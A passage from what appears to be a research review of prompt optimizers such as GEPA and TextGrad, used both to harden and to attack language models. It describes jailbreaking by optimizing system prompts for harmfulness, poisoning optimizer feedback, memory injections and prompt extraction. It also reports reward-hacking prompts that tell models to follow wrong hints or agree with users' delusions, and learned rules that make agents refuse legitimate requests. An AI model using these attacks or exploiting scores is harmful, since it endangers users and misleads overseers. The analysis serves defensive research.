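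On Qwen3 8B they also ran GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that changes the model's weights but not the prompt. GRPO samples a group of answers to each question, here 12, and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. It used 24,000 runs of the system per task, while GEPA used between about 1,800 and 7,100, roughly the same as MIPROv2. The table gives average scores over the six benchmarks. Trace is another optimizer that passes feedback backward through a system.

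| | Qwen3 8B | GPT-4.1 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Starting prompts | 45.2 | 53.0 |
| GRPO | 48.9 | not tested |
| Trace | not tested | 56.3 |
| MIPROv2 | 47.8 | 58.7 |
| TextGrad | not tested | 59.1 |
| GEPA | 54.9 | 65.2 |

GEPA beat GRPO on five of the six benchmarks and lost on AIME-2025, 32% to 38%. Several of the differences are small, and the main results include only one score per method and task, without showing how much it would vary between optimizer runs. The AIME test has only 30 problems, which the system attempted five times each. Merge raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by about another point but lowered Qwen3 8B's, mostly because the IFBench score fell from 38.6 to 28.2.

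The GRPO runs trained only a small set of added weights, which might have put reinforcement learning at a disadvantage, but training all the weights on a simplified version of HoVer left a similar gap. But in two of the three tasks in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026), no prompt fully matched reinforcement learning, although reinforcement learning needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many model calls as GEPA. GEPA's advantage is therefore clearest when runs are expensive or the weights can't be accessed.

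### How much the critique contributes

On GPT-4.1 Mini, TextGrad, which relies on critiques, finished less than half a point ahead of MIPROv2, which relies on scores. GEPA beat both by at least six points, but it differs from TextGrad in how it chooses candidates as well as in what information its critic receives.

Agrawal and colleagues tested different rules for choosing which prompt to revise, leaving the rest of GEPA unchanged, on Qwen3 8B and four of the benchmarks. GEPA's usual rule gained 12.4 points on average, compared with 6.1 for always revising the best candidate, as TextGrad does, and 5.1 for a beam of four, as in ProTeGi. About half of GEPA's improvement on these tasks therefore depended on which prompt it revised.

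Critiques seem to beat undirected rewriting. Pryzant and colleagues found that ProTeGi did 3.9% better than generating the same number of candidates without critiques. Melcer and colleagues, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, found an advantage for critiques on two of three benchmarks. They also compared the chain of separate comments used in TextGrad with a single request to read the results and write a better prompt. The chain did significantly better in only one of six comparisons, on logic puzzles. Leaving the correct answers out of the feedback caused a significant loss only on the same puzzles, and only when the optimizer adopted every rewrite without testing it.

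Having more candidates to choose from also helped. In a follow-up on the logic puzzles, Melcer and colleagues ran the optimizer 40 times without validation, and 15 times with validation at each setting from one to five candidates per round. Validation with five candidates beat no validation, but validation with one candidate made no significant difference. In that setting, most of the benefit seems to have come from having more chances to find a good prompt, not from rejecting bad rewrites, though rejection may matter more with an optimizer that often makes damaging changes.

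A search can even work without critiques if it tests enough prompts. *SPRIG* (Zhang, Ergen and colleagues, 2026) optimized system prompts by combining and mutating short instructions from a collection of 9,000. A small model, trained on the scores of earlier prompts, predicted which combinations were worth testing. Across 42 benchmarks and three models, a single system prompt per model improved the average score by about 10%, almost as much as ProTeGi did with a separate prompt for every benchmark. But the search scored 10,000 random prompts to train its predictor, then tested 100 more in each of 25 rounds. Critiques probably reduce the number of tests needed by suggesting sensible edits early, which matters most when each test takes a lot of compute.

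Zhang and colleagues improved the results further by running ProTeGi on top of the optimized system prompt. The results were weaker when they optimized a system prompt and a task prompt separately and then joined them. An operator who tunes a defensive passage in isolation should therefore retest it inside the full system prompt.

A critique can also be wrong and still help. Melcer and colleagues traced one example, the claim that logic puzzles always have definite answers, to a mistake by a model acting as judge. The judge had said that a partly undecidable puzzle had a complete solution, and the next critique turned this mistake into a general rule. When the feedback contained the real answers, the optimizer usually wrote softer and more accurate advice, but the model solving the puzzles often did not follow it and gave up early.

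### What current models gain

Newer models already do much of what models used to need optimized prompts to do. In October 2026, Giummarra and colleagues tested GEPA and SkillOpt on DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. Claude Opus 4.8 revised the prompts, starting from one-line versions. They also tried a prompt written by hand. The table shows changes from the one-line prompt, in percentage points, on 500 held-out HotpotQA questions and 250 problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH-500.

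| | HotpotQA, DeepSeek | HotpotQA, Qwen | MATH-500, DeepSeek | MATH-500, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA | −0.6 | 0.0 | +5.6 | +7.6 |
| SkillOpt | −6.2 | −3.2 | +0.4 | +3.6 |
| Handwritten prompt | −2.1 | −2.4 | +2.0 | +4.0 |

On HotpotQA the one-line prompt did best for both models. GEPA found nothing better for Qwen and returned the starting prompt unchanged. After a correction for the number of comparisons, GEPA's gains in mathematics and SkillOpt's losses on HotpotQA remained statistically significant, but SkillOpt's gain in mathematics did not.

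The result looks very different from that of Agrawal and colleagues, who used GEPA to raise Qwen3 8B's HotpotQA score from 42% to 62%. But their system had to find the relevant documents itself, and a prompt optimized for GPT-4.1 Mini on the same task included an instruction to use the second search to look for whatever the first had missed. Giummarra and colleagues gave their models ten paragraphs that included the necessary ones, and the one-line prompt already scored about 82%. They define headroom as the gap between the starting score and the best score any prompt could reach. No optimizer can gain more than the headroom, but it can't be measured directly because nobody knows the best possible prompt.

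Even a real gain in benchmark score may not reflect better reasoning. Giummarra and colleagues examined all 18 problems that DeepSeek got right only with GEPA's prompt. In 12 of them, the original run had used up its token limit and returned no visible answer. In the other six, the original answer was mathematically correct but in a format the scoring program did not recognize. GEPA's prompt included instructions to give only the final answer, in a specified format. They found no case in which GEPA's prompt corrected faulty reasoning. On Qwen, GEPA's prompt solved 22 problems that the one-line prompt missed, and missed three that the one-line prompt solved. Each prompt had one timeout, so the gain on Qwen did not come from avoiding timeouts.

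SkillOpt's failures resemble the long lists of exceptions that, in theory, should generalize poorly. One of its mathematics files included a fact about octahedrons and a special case for one right triangle, both evidently taken from particular training problems. On HotpotQA, its instructions for DeepSeek called for qualifying phrases, such as the census year with a population figure. This helped on a few of the questions used for selection but made many other answers too long.

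Most of these results come from a single optimization run. Giummarra and colleagues repeated the whole procedure for Qwen, and three of the four optimized texts differed from those of the first run. GEPA's gain in mathematics rose from 4.8 points to 7.6, and SkillOpt's loss on HotpotQA grew from 0.3 points to 3.2. Server failures affected the first run, so not all of the difference comes from the optimizers. Still, anyone comparing two hardened prompts from single runs should expect variation of several points.

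### Exploits in the optimized prompt

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats its purpose. In November 2026 Biddulph and Carroll gave GEPA three tasks with flawed scores. In the first, half of the multiple-choice questions came with a hint at a wrong answer, and the score rewarded the model for following it. In the second, users asked about delusional ideas, and the score rewarded agreement only if a user's history showed uncritical trust in AI. In the third, the model had to connect two words through a chain of common phrases and then criticize its own answer. The grader read the criticism, so the model could score lower by criticizing its answer honestly.

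GEPA often found the exploit and wrote it explicitly into the prompt. For each kind of hint, the highest-scoring prompt included an instruction to follow it. These prompts scored between 0.86 and 0.90 on the flawed measure but about 0.4 when scored against the correct answers, and the models followed between 94% and 100% of the wrong hints.

Biddulph and Carroll then checked how easily another model could spot the exploit. For models that exploited the score frequently, a monitor that read GEPA's prompt caught more cases than one that read the reasoning of a model trained by reinforcement learning. Most of their GEPA runs included instructions to look for exploits, because the optimizing models seemed reluctant to suggest them. Without those instructions, GEPA still found the exploit readily in the first task. In each of the other two tasks, only one run produced prompts that led the model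 to exploit the score more than 60% of the time. In the word-chain task, the monitor caught 32% of the exploits from that run, compared with 93% when GEPA had instructions to look for them and 1% with reinforcement learning.

In the word-chain task, a model that knew which exploit to look for removed the lines that encouraged the exploit from the prompts. The exploitation rate fell from 47% to 25%, and the score for what the task was meant to measure rose from 0.39 to 0.49. When the editing model received only a general definition of reward hacking, the rate fell only to 43%, because the model mistakenly treated an instruction to leave out criticism as harmless. In the other two tasks, the general definition worked about as well as knowing the specific exploit.

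Reading the prompt won't always reveal that a model exploits the score, because the prompt need not mention the exploit if the model already uses it without prompting. Some edited prompts also retained indirect cues, such as a description of the model's role that still encouraged it to copy a leaked answer.

### Tuning a defense against a fallible judge

An operator who hardens a system prompt faces the same problem if a model decides whether each attack succeeded. Suppose the judge misses a share m of the successful attacks and raises no false alarms:

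measured ASR = (1 − m) × true ASR

In a hypothetical example, 10% of attacks succeed with prompt A and the judge misses 10% of those, so the measured rate is 9%. With prompt B, 30% succeed, but the judge misses 80% of those because the prompt changes the style of the replies. The measured rate is then 6%, so the optimizer chooses B even though more attacks succeed with it.

The miss rate m depends on the prompt. A judge that is accurate on replies to the original prompt may be much less accurate on replies to the optimized one, because the optimizer favors prompts for which the judge makes lenient mistakes. Adding more attacks, or validating on separate ones, doesn't help if the same judge scores them.

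People can catch the problem by checking replies to the final prompt, especially those the judge labeled safe. Out of 100 attacks on prompt B, the judge would label 94 replies safe, but 24 of those would come from successful attacks. A reviewer who checked 20 randomly chosen "safe" replies would have a more than 99% chance of finding at least one successful attack. With prompt A, only one of the 91 "safe" replies would come from a successful attack.

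The operator should also read the optimized prompt, since this takes little effort and may reveal the exploit directly. The word-chain results suggest that they need to know how the judge works to do this well. An instruction about the format of replies may be a harmless style choice, or it may be why the judge no longer detects successful attacks.

### New data and new models

Agrawal and colleagues took the prompts that GEPA had optimized for Qwen3 8B and used them unchanged on GPT-4.1 Mini. The average gain was 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 points when GEPA optimized prompts for GPT-4.1 Mini directly.

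| Gain on GPT-4.1 Mini | Optimized for GPT-4.1 Mini | Optimized for Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | +31.0 | +27.7 |
| PUPA | +15.9 | +11.5 |
| AIME-2025 | +10.0 | +3.3 |
| LiveBench-Math | +5.9 | +1.1 |
| HoVer | +5.3 | +8.3 |
| IFBench | +4.9 | +2.0 |

Individual tasks varied widely around the average. Prompts for the two document-search tasks transferred well, perhaps because they explain how the search system works, which is equally useful to any model. Prompts for the mathematics tests lost most of their benefit. These results cover transfer only from a weaker model to a stronger one.

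Zhang and colleagues found that their optimized system prompts carried over to other languages better than task prompts did. The effect of model size is less clear, because the prompts generalize across sizes according to the abstract but have minimal effects on larger models according to the introduction. An operator who upgrades to a new model should therefore measure the benefit again.

GEPA's prompts generalize fairly well to new data of the same kind. Agrawal and colleagues found that scores dropped less from validation to test with GEPA than with MIPROv2, whereas earlier research had found that worked examples generalized better than instructions. They suggest that newer models are better at following instructions and learning from their own mistakes.

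IFBench is a harder test, and of these benchmarks it is the most like testing a defense on new attacks, because its 58 constraints are of kinds that did not appear in the tuning data. GEPA gained only 1.7 points on Qwen3 8B and 4.9 on GPT-4.1 Mini, well below its average gains of 9.6 and 12.2. On Qwen3 8B, GRPO and MIPROv2 scored slightly below the starting prompt, and the version of GEPA that always revised its best candidate scored 6.5 points below the starting prompt. IFBench may have less room for improvement than the other tasks, but the losses show that optimizing for one set of requirements can make a model worse at meeting others.

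## The same optimizers used for attack, and attacks on the optimizer

Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's objective on competition mathematics. They searched for a single instruction that, placed before each problem, would make a model fail as many problems as possible.

An instruction to give wrong answers would have met that goal trivially. Agrawal and colleagues therefore let the optimizer add material, but not contradict the task or leave out anything needed to solve it. If C is the set of instructions that satisfy these conditions, the problem is:

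min over p in C of [average accuracy of M(p, x) over problems x]

GEPA searched for an instruction using problems from the 2022 to 2024 editions of AIME, an American competition for high-school students. For the test, GPT-5 Mini attempted each of the 30 AIME 2025 problems five times. It got 76% right (114 of 150) with the original instruction and 10% (15 of 150) with the one GEPA found. Chance cannot plausibly explain a drop this large, even if all five attempts at a problem always had the same result, which would leave only 30 independent observations.

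Agrawal and colleagues read the responses and found that most had no actual answer in the required place, because the model had misunderstood the rule about answer format. The original instruction contained the same rule, so they blame its combination with the added material. The drop therefore doesn't measure lost mathematical ability. Giummarra and colleagues also traced GEPA's improvement on DeepSeek to fewer unfinished and badly formatted answers. In both cases the optimizer mainly changed whether the scoring program could find a correct answer. An answer missing from the final line is still a failure for any system that processes that line automatically.

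Agrawal and colleagues compare the result only with the original instruction, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from the search and how much any instruction with similar additions would have caused. They suggest rerunning such instructions on each new model as a standing test, which would give developers an estimate of worst-case performance alongside the usual average.

### Danger scores on four models

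Shamsi, Chekuru and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking*, used three standard optimizers against models' safety training. They took 150 seed prompts in equal numbers from two public collections, HarmfulQA and JailbreakBench, and had each optimizer look for a system prompt s that makes the replies as dangerous as possible:

max over s of [average of J(x, M(s, x)) over requests x]

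J is a danger score that GPT-5.1 assigned, from 0 (a clear refusal) to 1 (detailed, usable help with something harmful). The table shows the averages.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen3-8B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.65 |
| MIPROv2 | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| GEPA | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| SIMBA | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

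Every optimizer raised the score of every model. Claude was the only proprietary model that started out safer than the open-weight ones, and Gemini had the highest starting score of the four. Shamsi and colleagues nevertheless conclude that proprietary models start out safer.

The attacker in this study controls the system prompt. Anyone who downloads a model's weights or rents access as a developer has that control, but a customer typing into a bank's assistant does not. The experiment therefore measures how much protection the model's own training provides by itself. It doesn't test whether a hardened system prompt works, since this attacker would replace it.

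An average danger score is also not an attack success rate. Claude's average of 0.35 could mean that about a third of the replies were fully dangerous and the rest were refusals, or that every reply was borderline. The difference matters a great deal to an attacker with one particular aim.

Shamsi and colleagues don't describe a separate test set, so part of each gain may be specific to these 150 requests or to GPT-5.1's mistakes. They read 25 random replies and found the scores consistent with their own judgment, but even if they disagreed with none of the 25, the true error rate could be as high as 11%. These problems could explain the smallest differences in the table, especially since each result comes from a single random seed, but not a rise from 0.09 to 0.79.

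### What critiques are worth to an attacker

In Shamsi and colleagues' table, MIPROv2 beat GEPA on Llama and Qwen and averaged 0.53 over the four models, against 0.48 for GEPA. This contradicts their claim that SIMBA ranks first, GEPA second and MIPROv2 last for all models. Since GEPA learns from written criticism and MIPROv2 from scores, one might infer that critiques don't help an attacker.

The comparison is too uneven for that. GEPA ran on its "light" setting and MIPROv2 on "medium", while SIMBA had up to four steps with batches of 16. All three optimized only the judge's numeric score, although GEPA can also use written comments on each reply. SIMBA, which performed best throughout, isn't a purely numerical method, because it can also write rules.

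Critiques may help attackers most against well-defended models. GEPA, which uses critiques, gained 0.19 on Claude, the most resistant model, while MIPROv2 gained only 0.06. On Qwen, MIPROv2 gained 0.66 and GEPA 0.39. If a share q of the prompts an optimizer might propose would succeed, blind search needs 1/q attempts on average. A critique can therefore save about four attempts when q is one in five, but hundreds when q is one in a thousand. Gemini doesn't quite fit this pattern, because it was the least resistant model and GEPA still finished 0.03 ahead of MIPROv2 there. Settling the question would require running the same optimizer with and without critiques, with the same number of model calls, several seeds and new test requests.

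Melcer and colleagues showed that critiques usually help on harmless tasks, but Biddulph and Carroll found that extra text doesn't always help. They used reinforcement learning to teach a model to exploit flawed scores, then gave GEPA examples of its replies. Adding the model's reasoning to the examples never raised the reward significantly, and seemed to lower the reward in the word-chain task. If the same is true of attacks, hiding a model's reasoning while showing its replies may not slow an attacker down much.

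### Corrupting the feedback

Anyone who can influence the examples, scores or comments that a language-feedback optimizer uses can influence the prompt it produces. In *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) tested how far this can go. They ran TextGrad for 50 steps with ten queries per step, using GPT-4.1 both to answer the queries and to rewrite the system prompt. A separate reward model scored helpfulness, the stated goal. The queries came from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, with 100 used for optimization and 300 others for measuring the attack success rate.

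Their results table covers several kinds of attacker. The weakest can only submit harmful queries. A stronger one controls the score and makes it measure harmfulness instead of helpfulness, without changing the optimizer's instructions. A third cannot change the score, but submits queries containing fake feedback that the optimizer treats as real.

| Setup | Starting ASR | Highest later ASR |
|---|---|---|
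| Harmful queries, helpfulness score | 7% | 5% |
| Harmful queries, correctness score | 8% | 27% |
| Harm score in place of helpfulness | 7% | 54% |
| Harm score in place of helpfulness, GPT-5.1 | 1% | 24% |
| False feedback in queries | 7% | 30% |
| False feedback in queries, correctness score | 8% | 56% |
| False feedback, 90% of queries from a mostly harmless set | 8% | 18% |
| False feedback, with the proposed defense | 7% | 15% |

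Harmful queries alone made the system slightly safer, because the optimizer reacted to the first batch by telling the model to refuse such requests. When Zhao and colleagues scored correctness instead of helpfulness, that protection disappeared and the attack success rate rose to 27%, although nobody had tampered with the feedback. The helpfulness score apparently rewarded some caution as well, so an operator who replaces it with a narrower measure can make a system less safe even when no attacker is involved.

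Control over the score had a much larger effect. Replacing TextGrad with Trace gave almost the same result, a rise from 8% to 53%. GPT-5.1 was more resistant at every stage, but the success rate of attacks against it still rose from about 1% to 24%.

The proposed defense marks where each user's query begins and ends, so the optimizer can tell the query from the feedback. This cut the rise from 23 points to 7 and returned the average helpfulness score to its level without an attack. But the success rate still doubled. Zhao and colleagues also tested the defense only against the original attack, not one rewritten to get around the markings.

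They ran each experiment once and reported the highest of up to 50 measurements, so luck could add about 3 points to a result. That matters for the 7-point rise under the defense, but not for rises of 23 or 48 points.

These results seem to conflict with those of Melcer and colleagues, who found that wrong answers in the training data did little harm. They repeated the test with a model as critic, optimizing the critic's prompt as well, and again found no significant drop in accuracy. One possible explanation is that a wrong answer to a logic puzzle contains no general lesson, so the model answers as it usually would. But an optimizer can draw a general lesson from a score that consistently favors compliance, and state it in a sentence.

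Feedback can also enter through other people's prompts, as in a proposed form of joint optimization where each participant runs TextGrad on private data and a central server merges the resulting prompts. In *CPInj*, Liao, Zamanlooy and colleagues (2026) made one of three participants malicious. That participant also used TextGrad, but to make the merged prompt less accurate. Accuracy fell by an average of 22 points across three models and five reasoning benchmarks. The largest drop was on a medical benchmark, where Qwen3-32B fell from 81% to 18%. Two older attacks, which were not designed to survive repeated merging and rewriting, lowered accuracy by an average of 4 and 3 points.

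Detectors that examined each participant's prompt separately were unreliable. On one mathematics benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 82% without the attack, 44% with it, and 27% with both the attack and one of the detectors. Liao and colleagues did better by checking the merged prompt against the original task description, which reduced the average drop in accuracy to 6 points. GPT-4o still scored 23 points below its normal accuracy on one benchmark.

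### Hardening on live attacks

Zhao and colleagues attacked a loop meant to make a model more helpful. Although a hardening loop rewards resistance to attack, running it on live traffic also gives attackers some influence over the rules it produces, because they supply the failures that the critic has to explain.

In *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, Noor and Jiang (2026) show what can go wrong with Self-Evolving Defense (SED), which protects agents that use tools. After each task, a judging model decides whether the agent did something harmful. If so, another model writes a rule against that behavior, and SED gives the agent that rule in similar tasks later. This process closely resembles the critique-and-rewrite loop, except that SED doesn't test a new rule on harmless requests before adopting it.

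In a simulated workplace chat, Noor and Jiang let one prompt injection succeed in getting an outsider added to a private channel. The judge correctly identified the harm, but the resulting rule often treated adding people to channels as dangerous in itself. In ten runs, an agent based on a Nemotron model completed all 50 legitimate requests to add or invite people when SED's memory did not include this episode, and 18 when it did. With the episode included, the agent refused at least one legitimate request in every run, while its success on unrelated tasks stayed at 100%.

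The injection itself never succeeded again in 60 attempts, but all 60 repeated the attack that SED had learned from. This was only a fixed-attack test, and its attack success rate alone would make the defense look perfect.

The size of the effect varied, with a second batch of ten runs completing 52% of the legitimate requests, compared with 36% in the first. Further successful injections did not broaden the rule. Later harmless use brought the completion rate back to about 60–65%, but SED never deleted the rule.

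This attack works only if the agent falls for the first injection. GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 each resisted it in all 16 trials, so SED had no successful injection to learn from. An operator with a resistant model is therefore safe from this attack, but also has less need for the rules.

More direct attempts to corrupt SED failed. Noor and Jiang planted false evidence of harm in ten cases, and the judge never accepted it. The optimizer in Zhao and colleagues' experiments did accept false feedback, perhaps because it had no independent evidence to check it against, whereas SED's judge has a record of what the agent did. However, zero failures in ten cases is compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%.

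Two repairs helped. One gives the rule-writing model a similar harmless request along with the attack. It comes from Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Membrane*, whose guard stores the conditions for blocking a request together with the conditions for allowing a similar harmless one. Noor and Jiang's own repair tests each new rule before SED adopts it:

1. A model invents eight legitimate requests that resemble the flagged action.
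2. A fixed check looks for rules that forbid an action without an exception for the user's own instructions, and a model judges whether the rule would block any of the eight requests.
3. If the rule is too broad, the rule-writing model narrows it, at most twice.
4. SED adopts the narrowed rule if it still detects the original attack and is no longer too broad. Failing that, it keeps the narrowest version that detects the attack.

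With the Nemotron agent, the harmless example raised the completion rate from 52% to 82%, and the test raised it to 88%. With gpt-oss-120b, the example helped more, raising the rate from 44% to 72%, while the test raised it to 60%. Neither repair restored full performance, in part because agents sometimes refused legitimate requests even when the rule had the right exception.

A loop can also go wrong without an attacker. Noor and Jiang saw the judge classify harmless but sensitive actions, such as adding a colleague to a channel, as harmful, and each mistake can lead to a new rule. Learning can also make agents too permissive. According to *Appreciation Teaches Unauthorized Execution* (2026), agents that learn from ordinary user feedback become less resistant to prompt injection, even if no attacker influences what they learn. *When Experience Becomes Instruction* (2026) recommends checking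 where an experience came from, and whether it is relevant, before turning it into a lasting instruction. This suggests that a hardening loop should give the critic live attacks, but decide whether to adopt a rewrite by testing it on attacks and harmless requests that no outsider can alter.

### Unequal objectives

An attacker with a particular aim needs only one success, but the defender has to stop every attempt and keep harmless requests working, so the defender has to test more. One success proves that an attack works, but a defender needs about 300 independent attempts with no successes to show with 95% confidence that attacks of some kind succeed less than 1% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in wrongful refusals from 1% to 2%, the defender needs about 2,300 harmless requests with each version of the prompt.

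Harmless requests also far outnumber attacks in most systems. Suppose an assistant receives 100,000 requests a day, 100 of which are attacks. A new clause in the system prompt stops 50 more attacks a day but also blocks 1% of harmless requests, or 999 a day. That is about 20 harmless requests blocked for each additional attack stopped, which may be acceptable if the attacks could empty bank accounts but is hard to justify if they only produce rude text.

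Choi and colleagues measured this trade-off by testing a fixed safety reminder in the prompt against six jailbreak methods. The reminder lowered the attack success rate by 36 to 53 percentage points for four of the methods. For the other two, the rate was about 5 points higher with the reminder. Refusals of harmless requests rose in every case, from less than 2% to between 16% and 20%.

The formula for combining the two goals affects which defense an optimizer will choose. Choi and colleagues use the harmonic mean:

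F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

Here a is the share of harmful requests refused and b the share of harmless requests allowed. Against one of the six methods, the undefended model refused 8.1% of harmful requests and allowed 98.4% of harmless ones. The simple average of these shares is 0.53, while their harmonic mean is 0.15. An optimizer that maximizes the harmonic mean therefore gains more from raising the lower share than from raising the higher one by the same amount.

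An attacker can disrupt a service by making its defense stricter, so that it refuses more harmless requests, as the experiments with SED show. When Choi and colleagues corrupted 20% of what their guard learned from, the attack success rate barely changed, from 2.1% to 2.5%, but wrongful refusals rose from 10.8% to 15.4%.

The one-success rule does not describe every attacker. Agrawal and colleagues looked for one instruction that would work on many problems, and Shamsi and colleagues for one system prompt that would work on many requests. Both are harder than finding a separate attack for each target, so their averages may understate what an attacker with a single aim could do. Other attackers have competing goals, much as defenders do. In experiments by Liao and colleagues, the malicious participant had to do damage, survive the merging of prompts and escape detection. With GPT-4o-mini on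 the medical benchmark, the attack succeeded 11% of the time when its objectives had equal weight, and between 49% and 91% of the time under three unequal weightings. A version optimized only for damage succeeded 61% of the time when the server merged prompts without protection, but only 7% when the server checked the merged prompt against the original task.

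## Defensive prompts tuned against a fixed set of attacks

The simplest way to harden a prompt is to collect some attacks and tune the prompt until it stops them. An experiment from May 2026 tested how far such tuning generalizes by running one tuned prompt on six models, first against the attack from the tuning run and then against a revised attack.

### A suffix to protect an assistant's memory

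Many assistants save facts about their users and use them in later conversations. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) studied prompt injections that plant false facts among these memories. For example, a marketing page could get an assistant to save that its user prefers a certain brand of drink, and the assistant might then recommend that brand in conversations where the page never appears. An attack succeeded if the assistant saved a memory that a judging model matched to the one the attacker intended. The main test set, called the behavior subset, pairs 500 documents with false memories about users' preferences, beliefs and personal attributes. The agent subset has another 200 pairs, with memories meant to change how an agent uses its tools.

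The hand-written defense was a suffix of four rules at the end of the system prompt, such as treating instructions in documents as data. GEPA rewrote this suffix in two stages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted as critic and was told to propose general rules and avoid patches for particular examples. Each example ran on both Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.4-nano. A result was correct if the assistant saved a memory when the user asked for one and saved none when attacked. Suffixes longer than 1,200 characters lost up to 15% of their score.

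| | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Earlier, weaker version | Main attack |
| Tuning examples | 18 attacks, 6 harmless | 40 attacks, 10 harmless |
| Validation examples | 8 attacks, 4 harmless | 10 attacks, 2 harmless |
| Evaluation budget | 240 | 480 |
| Starting suffix, correct validation results | 11 of 24 | 6 of 24 |
| Best suffix, correct validation results | about 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |

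The second stage started from the best suffix of the first, whose correct results fell from about 22 to 6 when the attack got stronger. So it stopped at most 6 of the 20 attacks, and only 2 if it also handled the four harmless cases correctly. Pulipaka and colleagues had developed the main attack without any defense in place, so they had not aimed it at this suffix. This was close to a test against a new attack, and the suffix failed it even though the new attack was related to the old one.

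The final suffix got all 24 results right, but even a perfect score on 24 independent trials would be compatible with an error rate of up to 12%. The evidence here is weaker, because the 24 results came from only 12 examples and GEPA had explored 13 candidates.

The next table shows attack success rates on the behavior subset. For the last column, Pulipaka and colleagues optimized the attack again with a defense in place.

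| | No defense | Hand-written suffix | Tuned suffix | Tuned suffix, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 96.8% | 0.0% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 94.6% | 1.2% | 15.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 86.6% | 6.2% | 64.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 89.4% | 0.4% | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 21.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The third column comes from a fixed-attack test, since the second stage of tuning used the same attack. The suffix did very well against this attack, even when the documents or the attacker's goals changed. With documents in 20 languages other than English, the attack succeeded 7.5% of the time on Kimi and never on the other models. On the agent subset, it succeeded 2.5% of the time on Kimi and at most 2% of the time on the other models.

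Changing the attack itself raised success rates far more. On Kimi, the adapted attack succeeded 64.6% of the time on the behavior subset, 55.5% with the foreign-language documents and 37.5% on the agent subset. On DeepSeek, its success rate on the behavior subset was 25.2% according to the paper's tables and 21.8% according to its text, both large increases from 0.4%.

Pulipaka and colleagues present this as an adaptive test, but they adapted the attack on a small stand-in model, and a caption elsewhere in the paper suggests they built it around a different defense, one that marks documents as untrusted. If so, the last column is closer to a test against a new attack, and an attacker who worked directly against the suffix on each model might do better. The statistical uncertainty in each rate is about 4 points at most, which reflects only the choice of documents. Another tuning run or adapted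 attack could have produced quite different numbers.

The zeros for Gemini don't show any benefit from tuning, because the hand-written suffix had already stopped every attack. On Claude, tuning lowered the original attack's success rate from 21.0% to zero. The zero in Claude's last column is a smaller improvement, because the adapted attack was weaker than the original on this model, succeeding only 6.6% of the time against the hand-written suffix.

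### Why the suffix fails on Kimi

A change of model can't be the whole explanation, because GEPA had tuned the suffix partly on Kimi K2.5. In a separate test on 100 samples of the adapted attack, K2.5 saved a memory in 94% of cases with the hand-written suffix and in 38% with the tuned one. For GPT-5.4, the share fell from 86% to 1%, although the tuning had used only a smaller related model and not GPT-5.4 itself. Pulipaka and colleagues suggest that Kimi's way of following instructions is less compatible with the style of the suffix, which describes the result more than it explains it.

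The way documents reach the model may explain part of the pattern. The suffix's central rule is that only text the user typed can authorize a memory, so the model has to recognize where a document ends. To imitate real products, Pulipaka and colleagues put documents inside labeled tags for Claude and inside a structured record for Gemini. The other four models received plain text. With the tuned suffix, the adapted attack never succeeded on Claude or Gemini, but it sometimes succeeded on each of the other four. GPT-5.5 became harder to attack in the Claude or Gemini setup, though those setups also differ in their system prompts and memory tools.

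GPT-5.4 and Kimi both received plain text, so format cannot explain the gap between them. The wording of the suffix might explain it. Besides the general rule about typed requests, the suffix contains a longer description of what injected requests tend to look like, which closely fits the tuning attack. GEPA wrote this description despite being instructed to write general rules. A model that applies the general rule should resist any injected request, but one that looks for the listed features will miss an attack that lacks them. Testing the rule and the description separately would show whether Kimi relies on the description.

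A different defense, which marks each document as untrusted and repeats a warning immediately after it, produced almost the reverse ranking of models. With this defense, the adapted attack succeeded only 3.2% of the time on Kimi but 84.0% on GPT-5.4 and 67.4% on DeepSeek. The low figure for Kimi depends on the details of the attack. When Pulipaka and colleagues varied one feature of it in a smaller test, the success rate on Kimi ranged from 3% to 61%. They combined the markers with the hand-written suffix but report no results for combining them with the tuned suffix. That combination is worth testing because the two defenses fail on different models.

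Transfer is uneven outside memory attacks too. Liu and colleagues optimized a prompt on GPT-4.1-mini to detect injected essays, and the model flagged 84% of attacks. With the same prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 98% and the smaller GPT-4.1-nano flagged 15%.

### A shield against prompt extraction

System prompts often contain business rules or details of internal systems, which some attackers try to make a model reveal. In *PSM* (Prompt Sensitivity Minimization), Jawad and Brunel (2025) tuned a short passage, called a shield, that is added after the system prompt to prevent such leaks. Like OPRO, their optimizer uses scores but no critiques. In each of ten rounds, a model reads up to ten of the best shields so far, with their scores, and proposes five more.

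The score comes from 50 attacks. For each attack a, let r(a) be the share of the system prompt's words that reappear in the reply in their original order. The leakage score is:

L = (1/β) × ln(sum over a of exp(β × r(a))), with β = 10

This is a smooth approximation of the maximum, so the optimizer concentrates on the most successful attack in the set. It approximates the inner maximum in the defender's problem, but only over the 50 attacks. It also overestimates that maximum, since L is (ln 50)/10, or 0.39, when no attack recovers any words. Tuning could stop once L fell below 0.65, provided the shield had preserved enough usefulness. A shield can meet that limit even if each of the 50 attacks recovers a quarter of the prompt, or if one attack recovers 64% and the others recover nothing.

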